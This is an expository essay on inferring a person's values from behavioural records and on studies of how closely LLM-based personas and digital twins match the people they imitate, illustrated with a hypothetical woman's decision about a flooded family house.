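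To infer a person's goals, an observer records what the person did and in what circumstances, assumes a rule by which people get from goals to choices, and searches for goals that would have produced the recorded choices under that rule. Ng and Russell assumed that the person always chooses what is best by their own standards. Even so, they found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because then no choice is worse than any other. Ng and Russell narrowed the set with rules of thumb, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats other behaviour by the widest margin. These rules help choose among reward functions, but they aren't evidence that the person had the corresponding goals.

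Imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring the goals behind it, may fail when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. A program trained by imitation failed completely when two of the ant's legs stopped working, while a program that had inferred a reward function developed a new, crawling gait. Ruth's persona is in a similar position when it has to advise on a flood that she never saw. Inferring rewards also works outside simulations when there is enough data. Rawat and Rust report that one team used 110 million Google Maps trips, far more decisions than anyone makes about a family home, to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

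### Seven choices out of ten

People make mistakes even by their own standards, so much of the later work uses Boltzmann rationality, the noisy-choice rule that came up in connection with revealed preferences. For a single choice, it is:

P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a))

Here R(a), the reward from action a, replaces expected utility, and β is again the person's reliability in picking the better option. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each action's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions gives its probability. If β is negative, she tends to pick what is worse for her.

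Suppose that in forty years Ruth decided ten times whether to keep or sell a piece of family property, such as a field or a boat, and that she kept it seven times. If the ten choices are comparable, the rule gives:

ln(P(keep) / P(sell)) = β(R(keep) − R(sell))

The left-hand side is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. That number fixes the product of β and the value gap, but neither of them separately.

| β | R(keep) − R(sell) | What this would mean |
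|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.847 | She mildly preferred keeping property and followed that preference fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 8.47 | She strongly preferred keeping property but chose erratically |
| −1 | −0.847 | She mildly preferred selling and usually acted against her own preference |

Ten choices are also a small sample. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would keep the property at least seven times out of ten about 17% of the time. More data would remove the doubt about chance, but keeping the property 7,000 times out of 10,000 would still fit all three rows equally well.

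*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that changing the scale of the rewards can make no observable difference if the scale of the noise changes with it. If β were the same for everything Ruth decided, the first two rows would differ only in their units, because multiplying all her values by ten leaves their proportions unchanged. The difference matters if she was more reliable about some things than others, for example if she was calm about money but panicked about property. A persona that assumed one β for both would mistake the panic for weak attachment to the house and give the house too little weight against the family's savings.

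Ruth's choices alone can't rule out the third row, absurd as it looks. Suppose that higher offers made her more likely to sell. If she wanted the money, this suggests that she wasn't acting against her preferences. But higher offers would have had the same effect if she disliked money and acted against her preferences. Nobody would believe this second explanation, but that is because of what people know about human beings in general, not because of anything in Ruth's record.

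Researchers also interpret the noise in different ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who use this formula usually assume the person chose what was best for her, and that her choices look random only because the observer doesn't know all her reasons. Some machine-learning methods treat the same randomness as error. On the economists' view, Ruth had good reasons for her three sales, and the persona should try to find them out. If the sales were errors, the persona should give them less weight.

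Decisions about property also affect later decisions. Keeping a house leaves the owner free to sell it next year, so Ruth may have kept hers partly to put off the decision. Rawat and Rust show that when choices affect later ones, the log-odds give only differences in total long-run value, which includes everything the person expects to follow. To recover the rewards themselves, an analyst has to add assumptions about how patient Ruth was, what she expected to happen, and what one of the options was worth in every situation. Analysts studying readers of serialised fiction could plausibly set the value of giving up on a story at zero, but giving up a home has no similarly obvious value.

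### Separating goals from mistakes

A single number, β, is a crude description of how people fall short of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, replace it with a *planner*, which is any procedure for turning a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Her *policy* is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R together explain a policy π if:

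p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so could predict everything Ruth would ever do. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. Ruth could have wanted to get rid of everything she ever owned, and some planner would still make her act exactly as she did.

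This is a *no-free-lunch* result, meaning that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions about the problem. If an assistant has no information about how Ruth's goals led to her behaviour, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best available result, could be at least half the maximum possible.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that several useless explanations are among the simplest. One is that Ruth wanted nothing and her planner was a list of what she does. Another is that in every situation she wanted to do exactly what she did. A third is that she always chose the option she liked least. Once a program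 can describe her behaviour, it needs very little extra code to produce any of these.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects someone's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the strength of each such effect in her.

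This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short. But even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish Ruth's values from their opposites. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it produces the same behaviour and barely lengthens the program.

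The result matters for personas because a system that only predicts what Ruth would say resembles the explanation in which she wanted nothing. It could give every answer she would have given without any account of which choices served her and which were mistakes. Even perfect predictions would therefore not settle what the persona should do when her likely answer was a mistake.

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and which ways of pursuing it are reasonable. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call, which means matching his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. Either goal would lead her to call. Seeing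 how she reached her decision might show which goal she had. If she worked out the odds from the cards, she probably wanted the money, but if she relied on Bob's confident manner, she probably wanted him to win. Ruth's messages may contain traces of how she made decisions, but interpreting those traces correctly also requires assumptions.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

More can be learned if the rule connecting goals to choices is known. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume a known rule and unlimited data, and work out which reward functions would produce exactly the same evidence. No amount of that evidence could distinguish between them. When more than one reward function fits the evidence, the reward function is only *partially identifiable*.

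| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions of someone who always chooses the best option | Which options were best in the situations she reached | How much better they were, and nearly everything about situations she never reached |
| Noisy choices, with β known | How much better each option was in the long run | How the value was spread over time and over the possible results of an action |
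| Noisy comparisons of all possible sequences of events, including very short ones, with β known | The reward for every event that could happen | Rewards for impossible events |
| The same comparisons without noise | The order of preference | The exact size of the differences |

Noise in a person's choices can make comparisons more informative. If Ruth always picked the better of two options, her answers would show only which one she preferred. If she sometimes picked the worse one, and did so more often when the options were close in value, the frequency of her mistakes would show how close they were. But this works only if her mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly and she makes each comparison many times, and her interviewer asked about the house only once.

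How value is spread over time matters to Ruth's children. Suppose she valued each future year at 95% of the one before it, in a simplified model with no end date. She might have gained 1 unit of value from every year she lived in the house, or she might have gained nothing from living there but expected a one-time loss of 20 units if she ever sold it. Both reward functions would produce the same choices between keeping and selling, because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. After a flood, though, they could lead to different advice. A year in which nobody could use the house would weaken the case for keeping it if she valued living there, but not if she only minded selling it.

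Skalse and colleagues show that if the consequences of actions change, the original evidence may place essentially no limit on the rewards inferred for the changed situations. This result requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out as well as on the action itself, which seems reasonable for a person deciding about a house. However, Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. Ruth's life before and after her husband's death might provide two such environments, but only if her values stayed the same. The proof also doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which remains even when the observer knows what a person would do in every situation.

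Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If every reward function that fits Ruth's record favours mending a leaking tap, the persona doesn't need to know which one was hers. The ambiguity matters only where those functions favour different choices, as they probably do on whether to sell the flooded house.

Her beliefs matter as well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict what an AI agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent chooses what it expects to be best, that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment, and that the observer can see how well each decision turned out. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Some new patients take a second drug that changes their blood pressure. The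 AI could have either of two internal models that agree about everything seen so far but favour different treatments for these patients.

Likewise, two women who both wanted to keep a dry house and provide for their grandchildren might disagree about what to do with a wet house because they had different beliefs about whether repairs would last. Bellot and colleagues also give a condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. A persona might then know that Ruth would not have left the house to rot, but not whether she would have repaired or sold it.

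### Adding knowledge about people

One way to narrow the possibilities is to use what psychologists know about human error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers can add details such as known biases to the model by hand, or try to learn from data how people get from goals to choices. For example, many people give too much weight to the near future. If Ruth did, her attempts to sell may show how frightened she was by the next bill, but little about what she wanted for the family.

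But a bias that is common in experiments may have been weak or absent in Ruth, and someone has to decide what counts as a bias. People often demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it. An economist might call this an error and correct for it, while Ruth might have called it loyalty to the house. More observations could show how strong the tendency was in her, but not whether to correct for it, because that is a judgement about what she had reason to do.

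Small errors in these assumptions can also matter a lot. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a wide class of models is also not robust to mistakes about how much someone discounts the future or what her actions lead to. These mathematical results don't show how often such errors occur with real people, but they are a reason to check whether a persona's advice stays the same when its assumptions about Ruth change slightly.

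People also learn as they make choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone still working out how to get what she wants. They consider learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy disappears over time, and learners whose choices gradually come to follow the noisy-choice rule. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Ruth's later decisions deserve more weight if she was learning what the house meant to her. But the same record could also fit a change in her values, in which case giving the later decisions more weight would favour one period of her life over another.

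What Ruth said about her wishes and regrets can help a persona work out her values, especially where she gave reasons. But speaking is also something she did, so the persona needs assumptions about how her words related to her wishes. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that Ruth wanted the house kept whatever happened, and assumes that a woman who wanted this would say "never sell" 90% of the time. If a woman who didn't want it would say this only 10% of the time, Ruth's statement raises the probability to 90%. If such a woman would say it 60% of the time, because it is the polite thing to say about a family home, the probability rises only to 60%. The interview alone can't show which of these assumptions is right for Ruth.

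Ruth's own account of her mistakes can't settle everything either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people fail to notice some of their own biases. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one answer. On a day when the bills were paid, Ruth might have said that her second attempt to sell was foolish, and a month later that it was sensible. A builder could reasonably decide to trust what she said when she was calm, but that would be a normative assumption about which of her judgements should count.

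Language models may already contain many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. They learn from a vast amount of text in which people explain themselves, blame each other and make excuses. A model can therefore treat it as unlikely that Ruth hated money or that she always chose what she liked least. This probably rules out the most absurd explanations. It is the most promising of these replies because nobody has to write the assumptions down.

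However, a model's picture of people can be wrong. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared language models' simulations and predictions with a large dataset of human decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, assumed that people were more rational than they were, though newer models may differ. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models reflect how people expect others to behave, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. A persona with this fault might infer a considered reason for a decision that Ruth made because she was tired.

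Where Ruth left little evidence of what she wanted, the persona's answer will depend mostly on what people like her usually want. Even if it is right about them, it could be wrong about her, because she may have been unusual. Comparing its predictions with things she said could expose some of these errors. Someone could have asked her while she was alive whether her attachment to the house was a value or a bias, but this comparison couldn't show which it was, because a persona could make the same predictions in either case.

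### What the record leaves out

So far the evidence has been a fair sample of what Ruth did, but real archives are rarely fair samples. Selling property produces letters from agents and solicitors, while a decision to keep it may leave no trace. The effect on the earlier calculation is:

ln(odds in the record) = ln(true odds) + ln(r_keep / r_sell)

Here the odds are of keeping rather than selling, and r_keep and r_sell are the chances that each kind of decision is recorded. If all three of Ruth's sales left letters but only three of her seven decisions to keep did, the record would contain three of each. The log-odds would fall from 0.847 to zero, and the persona would infer that she had no preference. A larger archive with the same recording rates would only make the persona more confident.

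Records can also leave out the circumstances of a choice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an inferred reward can include the effects of constraints and beliefs that the data omit. If Ruth's husband had debts and she had no real choice about the three sales, they are weak evidence of what she valued. Without them, all seven remaining decisions would be decisions to keep. With β fixed at any positive value, the best-fitting value gap would be infinite, so the analyst would need a further assumption to get a usable answer. The persona could treat Ruth as mildly attached to property or as unwilling ever to part with it, depending on a fact about her husband's finances that may not appear in her messages.

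People also behave differently when they know they are being recorded. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly about AI systems that can tell when they are being tested. It notes that proofs that goals can be inferred from behaviour typically assume the behaviour doesn't depend on how the data are collected. Ruth probably expected her children to hear the interview. She may have said "never sell" partly to please them, or kept quiet about money to avoid worrying them. People also choose their public posts for an audience. Private messages are less guarded, but each was still written for one particular reader.

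An archive may be one-sided in other ways. If Ruth wrote to her former colleague mainly when she was worried, the messages will contain more of her doubts about the house than of her ordinary pleasure in it. If she saw her sister every day, their most important conversations, including the one about machines speaking as her, may have left no written record. When the archive doesn't mention a subject, it may have bored her, or it may have mattered so much that she discussed it only in person, so the persona shouldn't treat silence as indifference.

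Correcting for these gaps requires information from outside the archive. Ruth's sister might remember offers that Ruth turned down without writing to anyone, and her bank statements might show which sales she could have avoided. Her children could probably add the most, but they stand to gain or lose from the sale, and they may have chosen which messages the company received.

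## How closely do present models match the people they imitate?

Builders can test a persona, even one based on an incomplete archive, by asking it and the original person the same questions. Researchers have now done this with thousands of living people. Much of the difference between two well-known results, 85% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20, comes from how the researchers scored the answers.

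### Three ways to score a persona

Suppose five people rate a statement from 1 to 7, and their answers are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. A model says 5 for everyone. It is off by one point for two of the five people, so its average error is 0.4. Many studies turn this into an accuracy score by dividing the error by the length of the scale, here 6 points, and subtracting the result from 1:

1 − 0.4/6 = 0.93

The model scores 93% without information about any of the five. Other studies count only exact matches, and by that measure the same model would score 60%. The two kinds of accuracy aren't comparable, because the first gives most of the credit for a near miss and the second gives none.

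People don't always repeat their own answers, and a persona shouldn't be expected to predict a person better than that person could. Some researchers therefore divide a persona's accuracy by test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer some weeks later. The result is *normalised accuracy*. But suppose that 60 of 100 elderly homeowners would sell after a flood, that 40 would keep the house, and that each would repeat their answer 80% of the time. A model that says "sell" for everyone is right 60% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 60/80, or 75%, even though it is wrong about every owner who would keep the house.

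A persona can match a person's answers more often than she matches them herself. If Ruth's answer to a yes-or-no question departs from her settled view one time in ten, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A persona that always gave her settled view would match her 90% of the time. Dividing 90% by 82% gives a normalised accuracy of about 110%.

The third measure is correlation across people. It measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question have personas that also gave higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It is undefined in the example above because the model's answers never vary. A set of personas that always answered one point too low would have an accuracy of 0.83 but a correlation of 1.

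Some researchers instead calculate a correlation across all of one person's answers. This can be high even if the model has captured nothing particular to that person, because almost everyone agrees more strongly that they love their children than that they enjoy filling in forms. When Park and colleagues gave a model only a person's demographic details, its scores for that person's five personality traits had a correlation of 0.73 with the real ones. Yet its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if it had given everybody the average score.

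### Where the 85% comes from

After their two-hour interviews, the 1,052 participants in that study answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The model's input never included the answer it had to predict.

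The 85% figure comes from the original 2024 analysis, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the interviews. It is normalised, meaning that the agents replicated participants' survey responses "85% as accurately as the individuals replicated their own answers two weeks later" (Stanford HAI, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*). *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, the April 2026 revision, puts the interview figure at 83%. An online copy of the abstract, *generative agent simulations of 1 000 people*, adds 86% for interviews and surveys together and 74% for demographics alone.

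More recent papers, including *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), quote two figures from the current version of Park and colleagues' paper, which replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model exactly matched 72.8% of participants' answers when it had both their interviews and their other survey answers, while participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, so this simulation is better than the one behind the familiar 85% figure, even though 72.8% is the lower number.

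The table shows the current results. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the gap between the most common answer (59.3%) and participants' agreement with themselves (79.5%) each simulation closes.

| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
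| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

A normalised accuracy of 76% is barely higher than the score from giving every participant the same answer. The rich simulations score much higher, and their advantage must come from the information they contain about each individual.

Some of that advantage comes from biography. Park and colleagues used a model to check whether each interview contained the answers to the survey questions. They found that the average transcript included about 10% of the answers explicitly and 41% either explicitly or by implication. The combined share was 70% for facts and behaviour but only 24% for social and moral attitudes, which participants almost never stated explicitly. A persona can get Ruth's marital status right by reading it in the transcript,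 but would usually have to do some guessing about her view on assisted dying.

The way people talked added very little to accuracy. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed most of the interviewee's own language, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. It was still 67.1% with a random fifth of the transcript.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on personality clones, calls the original result the strongest evidence on how well a clone matches its target, but notes that it measures recorded answers, not whether people who know the target could tell the two apart. Three of the study's authors also have a commercial interest. They co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

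### Nineteen studies with new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based at Columbia University, tested digital twins on a much wider range of questions. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They put each person's answers into a model's prompt to create a twin. Then they invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and gave the twins the same tasks. The topics included hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy, and whether to share a particular news article.

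| What the model received | Accuracy (distance on the scale) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved the twins' accuracy, and the difference between the full twins and the demographic ones was small enough to be chance. The benefit was clearer in the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, but that correlation was still low, at 0.197. Squaring it shows that a twin's answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

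The twins were more useful for groups. Their average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as close as a researcher would get by asking ten real people. That might be good enough for early market research, but Ruth's children want to know about her specifically.

Part of the contrast with Park and colleagues' results comes from the measures. On survey questions with ordered answers, they report a correlation of 0.64 between their best simulations and the participants, compared with 0.76 between the participants' own repeated answers. Their method estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which tends to be higher than the correlation between raw answers. But that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.64 and 0.20.

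The newer model doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by only about four points on the General Social Survey, so GPT-4o with the same information already beat the most common answer by about nine. More likely, Park and colleagues' survey questions were closer to the information the model already had. Someone's views on abortion and church attendance are a good guide to her views on school prayer, but a much weaker guide to whether she would apply for a job after reading a certain advertisement. If so, Ruth's persona should do best on subjects close to those she discussed, which may or may not include a flooded house.

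### What sets one person apart

A low correlation could mean that the twins are poor or that people are unpredictable. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate the two explanations by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + stable deviation + noise

The stable deviation is the part of a person's difference from the average that would appear again if someone repeated the question, and the noise is the part that would change. Twin-2K-500 repeated some of its questions about four weeks later, which allowed Ahn and colleagues to estimate both. In that dataset, 61.2% of the variation around the average answers was stable. People were therefore fairly predictable, and most of what the twins missed was stable deviation rather than noise.

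Ahn and colleagues then split the stable deviation into two parts. A person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, as a cheerful person might on most questions, accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. Deviations on particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but coriander less, accounted for the other 54.8. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of the question-by-question deviations. People's own answers from four weeks earlier recovered 58% of the question-by-question deviations.

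In Ruth's case, the average answer is what most people would do about a flooded house. Her general tendency might be caution about everything. Her attachment to this one house would be a deviation on a single question, and the twins mostly missed deviations of that kind.

Ahn and colleagues also compared the twins with a baseline that predicts each person will give the average of everyone else's answers to the same question. The baseline beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This is a demanding comparison, because the baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, and we have none about Ruth's cellar. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how the average answer would have scored.

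The twins contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant's predictions to a different participant, the small association between predicted and real deviations almost vanished. The same records may also contain more information about individuals than the language model extracted. A standard statistical method, trained on the earlier records and on other participants' answers to the target question, explained two to three times as much of the deviations as the language model did.

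The model did better on questions related to values. On ten questions about which policies people supported, it recovered about a quarter of the stable question-by-question deviations, compared with less than a hundredth on 29 other questions, where people's answers were nearly as stable. A persona could therefore be tolerably accurate about someone's politics but nearly useless for predicting how she judges a gamble.

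### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five patterns in the twins' errors. Park and colleagues looked for the same patterns in their simulations with Opus 5.5, and their results give some idea of which ones richer information can reduce.

*Insufficient individuation* means that a twin's answers are closer to the model's default answers than to the person's. Park and colleagues found this when the model had only demographic details. Its answers agreed 75% of the time with those of a simulation that had no information about anyone, and 61% of the time with the person's. When the model had interviews and surveys, its answers agreed 64% of the time with that simulation's and 73% of the time with the person's.

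*Stereotyping* means answering as a typical member of the person's demographic group would. Simulations based on a short paragraph that people wrote about themselves were nearly 16 points closer to the stereotype than to the person. Those based on interviews and surveys were about 4 points closer to the person than to the stereotype. This is an improvement, but the margin is too narrow to reassure someone who is unusual for their group.

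*Representation bias* means twins match some kinds of people better than others. Richer information reduced the gaps in accuracy between people with different levels of education and income, but the gap for religious attendance grew slightly, from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

A twin shows *ideological bias* when its answers lean towards one political side regardless of the person's own views. Park and colleagues found almost none in either kind of simulation, so the bias may depend on the model or the questions.

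*Hyper-rationality* has been the most persistent mismatch. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave twins classic problems on which people make predictable mistakes. In one, an irrelevant number normally sways people's estimate of how many African countries there are. Twins running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In another, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, which psychologists attribute to a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five models.

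A twin that leaves out mistakes its original would have kept isn't necessarily closer to what she would want on reflection, because those mistakes weren't removed through reflection from her point of view. Some of the people who refuse the vaccine may be confused about the risk, while others may believe, after careful thought, that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The model replaces both groups' answers with the same sensible-looking choice. If Ruth belonged to the second group, what looked like a corrected error in her twin would be the loss of one of her values.

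In economic games the problem is even more plainly about values, because the "rational" choice is the one that earns the player the most money. A hyper-rational twin of a generous woman would therefore act selfishly. Interviews and surveys didn't improve Park and colleagues' predictions of these choices, and they left the bias about as large as before. None of the simulations predicted individual choices better than the average choice did. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, replaced the bias towards earnings with a bias towards contributing too much.

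Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how this translates into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The interviews also contained little evidence of how participants would play. No participant said so directly, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Asking participants about lending money to relatives might produce better results.

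### Old posts and passing time

Most archives consist of whatever a person happened to write, which may be worse material than an interview. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more text didn't systematically reduce the error. They did better with people who scored near the middle on each trait than with very anxious or very outgoing people, as we would expect if they were mostly guessing the average.

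These models were GPT-4 and versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all old by now, so newer ones might infer more from the same posts. But Zhang and Ma got a broadly similar result with newer models. In their personality tests, a small set of closely related answers worked almost as well as all the information they had about a person. Relevance to the question seems to be what matters, and ten years of messages about lifts, birthdays and parking may contain very little that is relevant.

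Zhang and Ma also used data from a panel of people who answered the same surveys repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied the date and the news events in the prompt to see whether this context would improve the twins' predictions. The predictions hardly changed, even though the models usually recognised the date and events. A new survey can correct the twin of a living person, but a persona of someone dead has to judge a world that person never saw, and these results give little reason to trust its judgments.

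### Twins that meet people for their originals

Questionnaires test one answer at a time, whereas companies increasingly want twins that act. Ye and colleagues used recordings of video calls between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they liked each other. They built a twin of each of 710 people from that person's other calls. Then they had the twins of people who had met talk to each other, and compared the outcome with the real ratings.

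The model's ratings of simulated conversations had a rank correlation of 0.28 with how much the two real people had liked each other, nearly as high as the 0.32 it achieved by reading their real conversation. The correlation disappeared when Ye and colleagues substituted a conversation between a different pair, so the ratings reflected something about how those two people got on.

The twins were much worse at reproducing their originals' judgements. Asked which of the two people had liked the other more, they were right in 53 to 54% of pairs, no better than expected by chance. They were also too harsh, giving average ratings of around 4.4 where the real people gave 6.0. Telling a twin its original's average past rating corrected most of the harshness, but the twin then relied too heavily on that number. When the researchers gave it someone else's past ratings instead, its judgements were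 no longer related to its original's.

In a test that Ye and colleagues had specified in advance, adjusting the model to sound more like the people it imitated did not improve the twins' predictions of liking, and in a later exploratory round it made the predictions worse. The ordinary twins predicted liking best, though they sounded least like any particular person. Twins fine-tuned on real speech repeated whole sentences in around 70% of conversations, compared with 6% for the ordinary twins. A better method of imitating speech might not cause these problems.

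The experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, because the data agreement didn't allow the researchers to send the recordings to an outside company. A larger model might judge better.

### Can a persona fool someone's friends?

Friends can notice things that no questionnaire covers. In the Personal Imitation Game, devised by Wellyanto and colleagues, a judge has to tell a friend from an impersonator. They played it with a persona of one of the paper's authors, and 20 of his friends and colleagues took part.

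In ten rounds, the persona competed with a human friend to pass as the author, and the judges chose the persona seven times. In 20 rounds, the persona competed with the author himself, and the judges correctly chose the author 13 times. Coin tosses would produce a result at least as lopsided as the first about 34% of the time and as the second about 26% of the time. The persona would have needed to win at least nine of the ten rounds against the friend for that result to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

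Wellyanto and colleagues accordingly treat the results as suggestive. The 13 out of 20 is compatible with friends recognising the author anywhere from about 43% to 82% of the time, so it doesn't show that friends can't tell the difference. The rules also disqualified players who tried to win by asking personal questions unrelated to the topic, a stranded elephant. The game therefore tested whether a persona could discuss that topic in the author's manner, but left out much of what friends know about each other.

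The Individual Turing Test found that acquaintances were much harder to fool than strangers. But in that study fine-tuning did better on tone and retrieval did better on opinions, so a friend who judges by tone might pick the version that reproduces the person's opinions less accurately.

In an older example, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and Eric Schwitzgebel fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his real answer to a philosophical question from among five. They succeeded about half the time, compared with the one in five expected from guessing. This was impressive for a model from 2020, but Dennett had spent fifty years publishing his opinions and the reasons for them, and very few people leave a record like that.

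### Do stronger models do better?

Newer models match people more closely on some tests. Besides its four-point gain on the General Social Survey, Opus 5.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o at predicting personality. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, while two earlier DeepSeek models reproduced seven each, so models' hyper-rationality may not be permanent.

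On other tests, newer models do no better than older ones. Opus 5.5 was no better than GPT-4o at the economic games overall, and slightly worse with interviews alone. It also exaggerated the effects of psychology experiments more than GPT-4o did. Ahn and colleagues report that on the Columbia questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of people's individual deviations than the older GPT-4.1. None of these studies tested Opus 5.5 on the Columbia questions, so the strongest recent models may still do better there.

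Fine-tuning has mixed effects too. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% by training an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. But in the two cases that Ahn and colleagues examined, models captured less of what was distinctive about people after fine-tuning than before. In the Columbia data, fine-tuning made the answers vary almost as much as real people's answers, but the variation too often failed to match the actual differences between individuals. A population of such twins would look realistic even though each twin could be a poor match for the person it imitates.

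### What this says about values

Survey answers are some evidence of a person's values. Someone who knows that Ruth supported assisted dying, distrusted banks and prayed every day knows something about what mattered to her, and a good twin can now predict many such answers. But a twin could correctly predict whether Ruth would sell without capturing her reasons. Only a further question, such as what she would do after prices fall, would test that.

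The tests also treat the person's actual answer as correct, so a twin scores higher for repeating a careless or prejudiced answer than for giving the one she would have endorsed. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the twin has her values wrong. It may have differed from her only in her lapses, although the results from the economic games make that doubtful.

A convincing voice is even weaker evidence that a persona has the person's priorities right, and it should not make anyone more confident that it does. Park and colleagues could remove most of a person's language with almost no loss of accuracy, and when Ye and colleagues tried to add a person's language, the persona's judgement did not improve. This is awkward for families, who can check the voice more easily than anything else.

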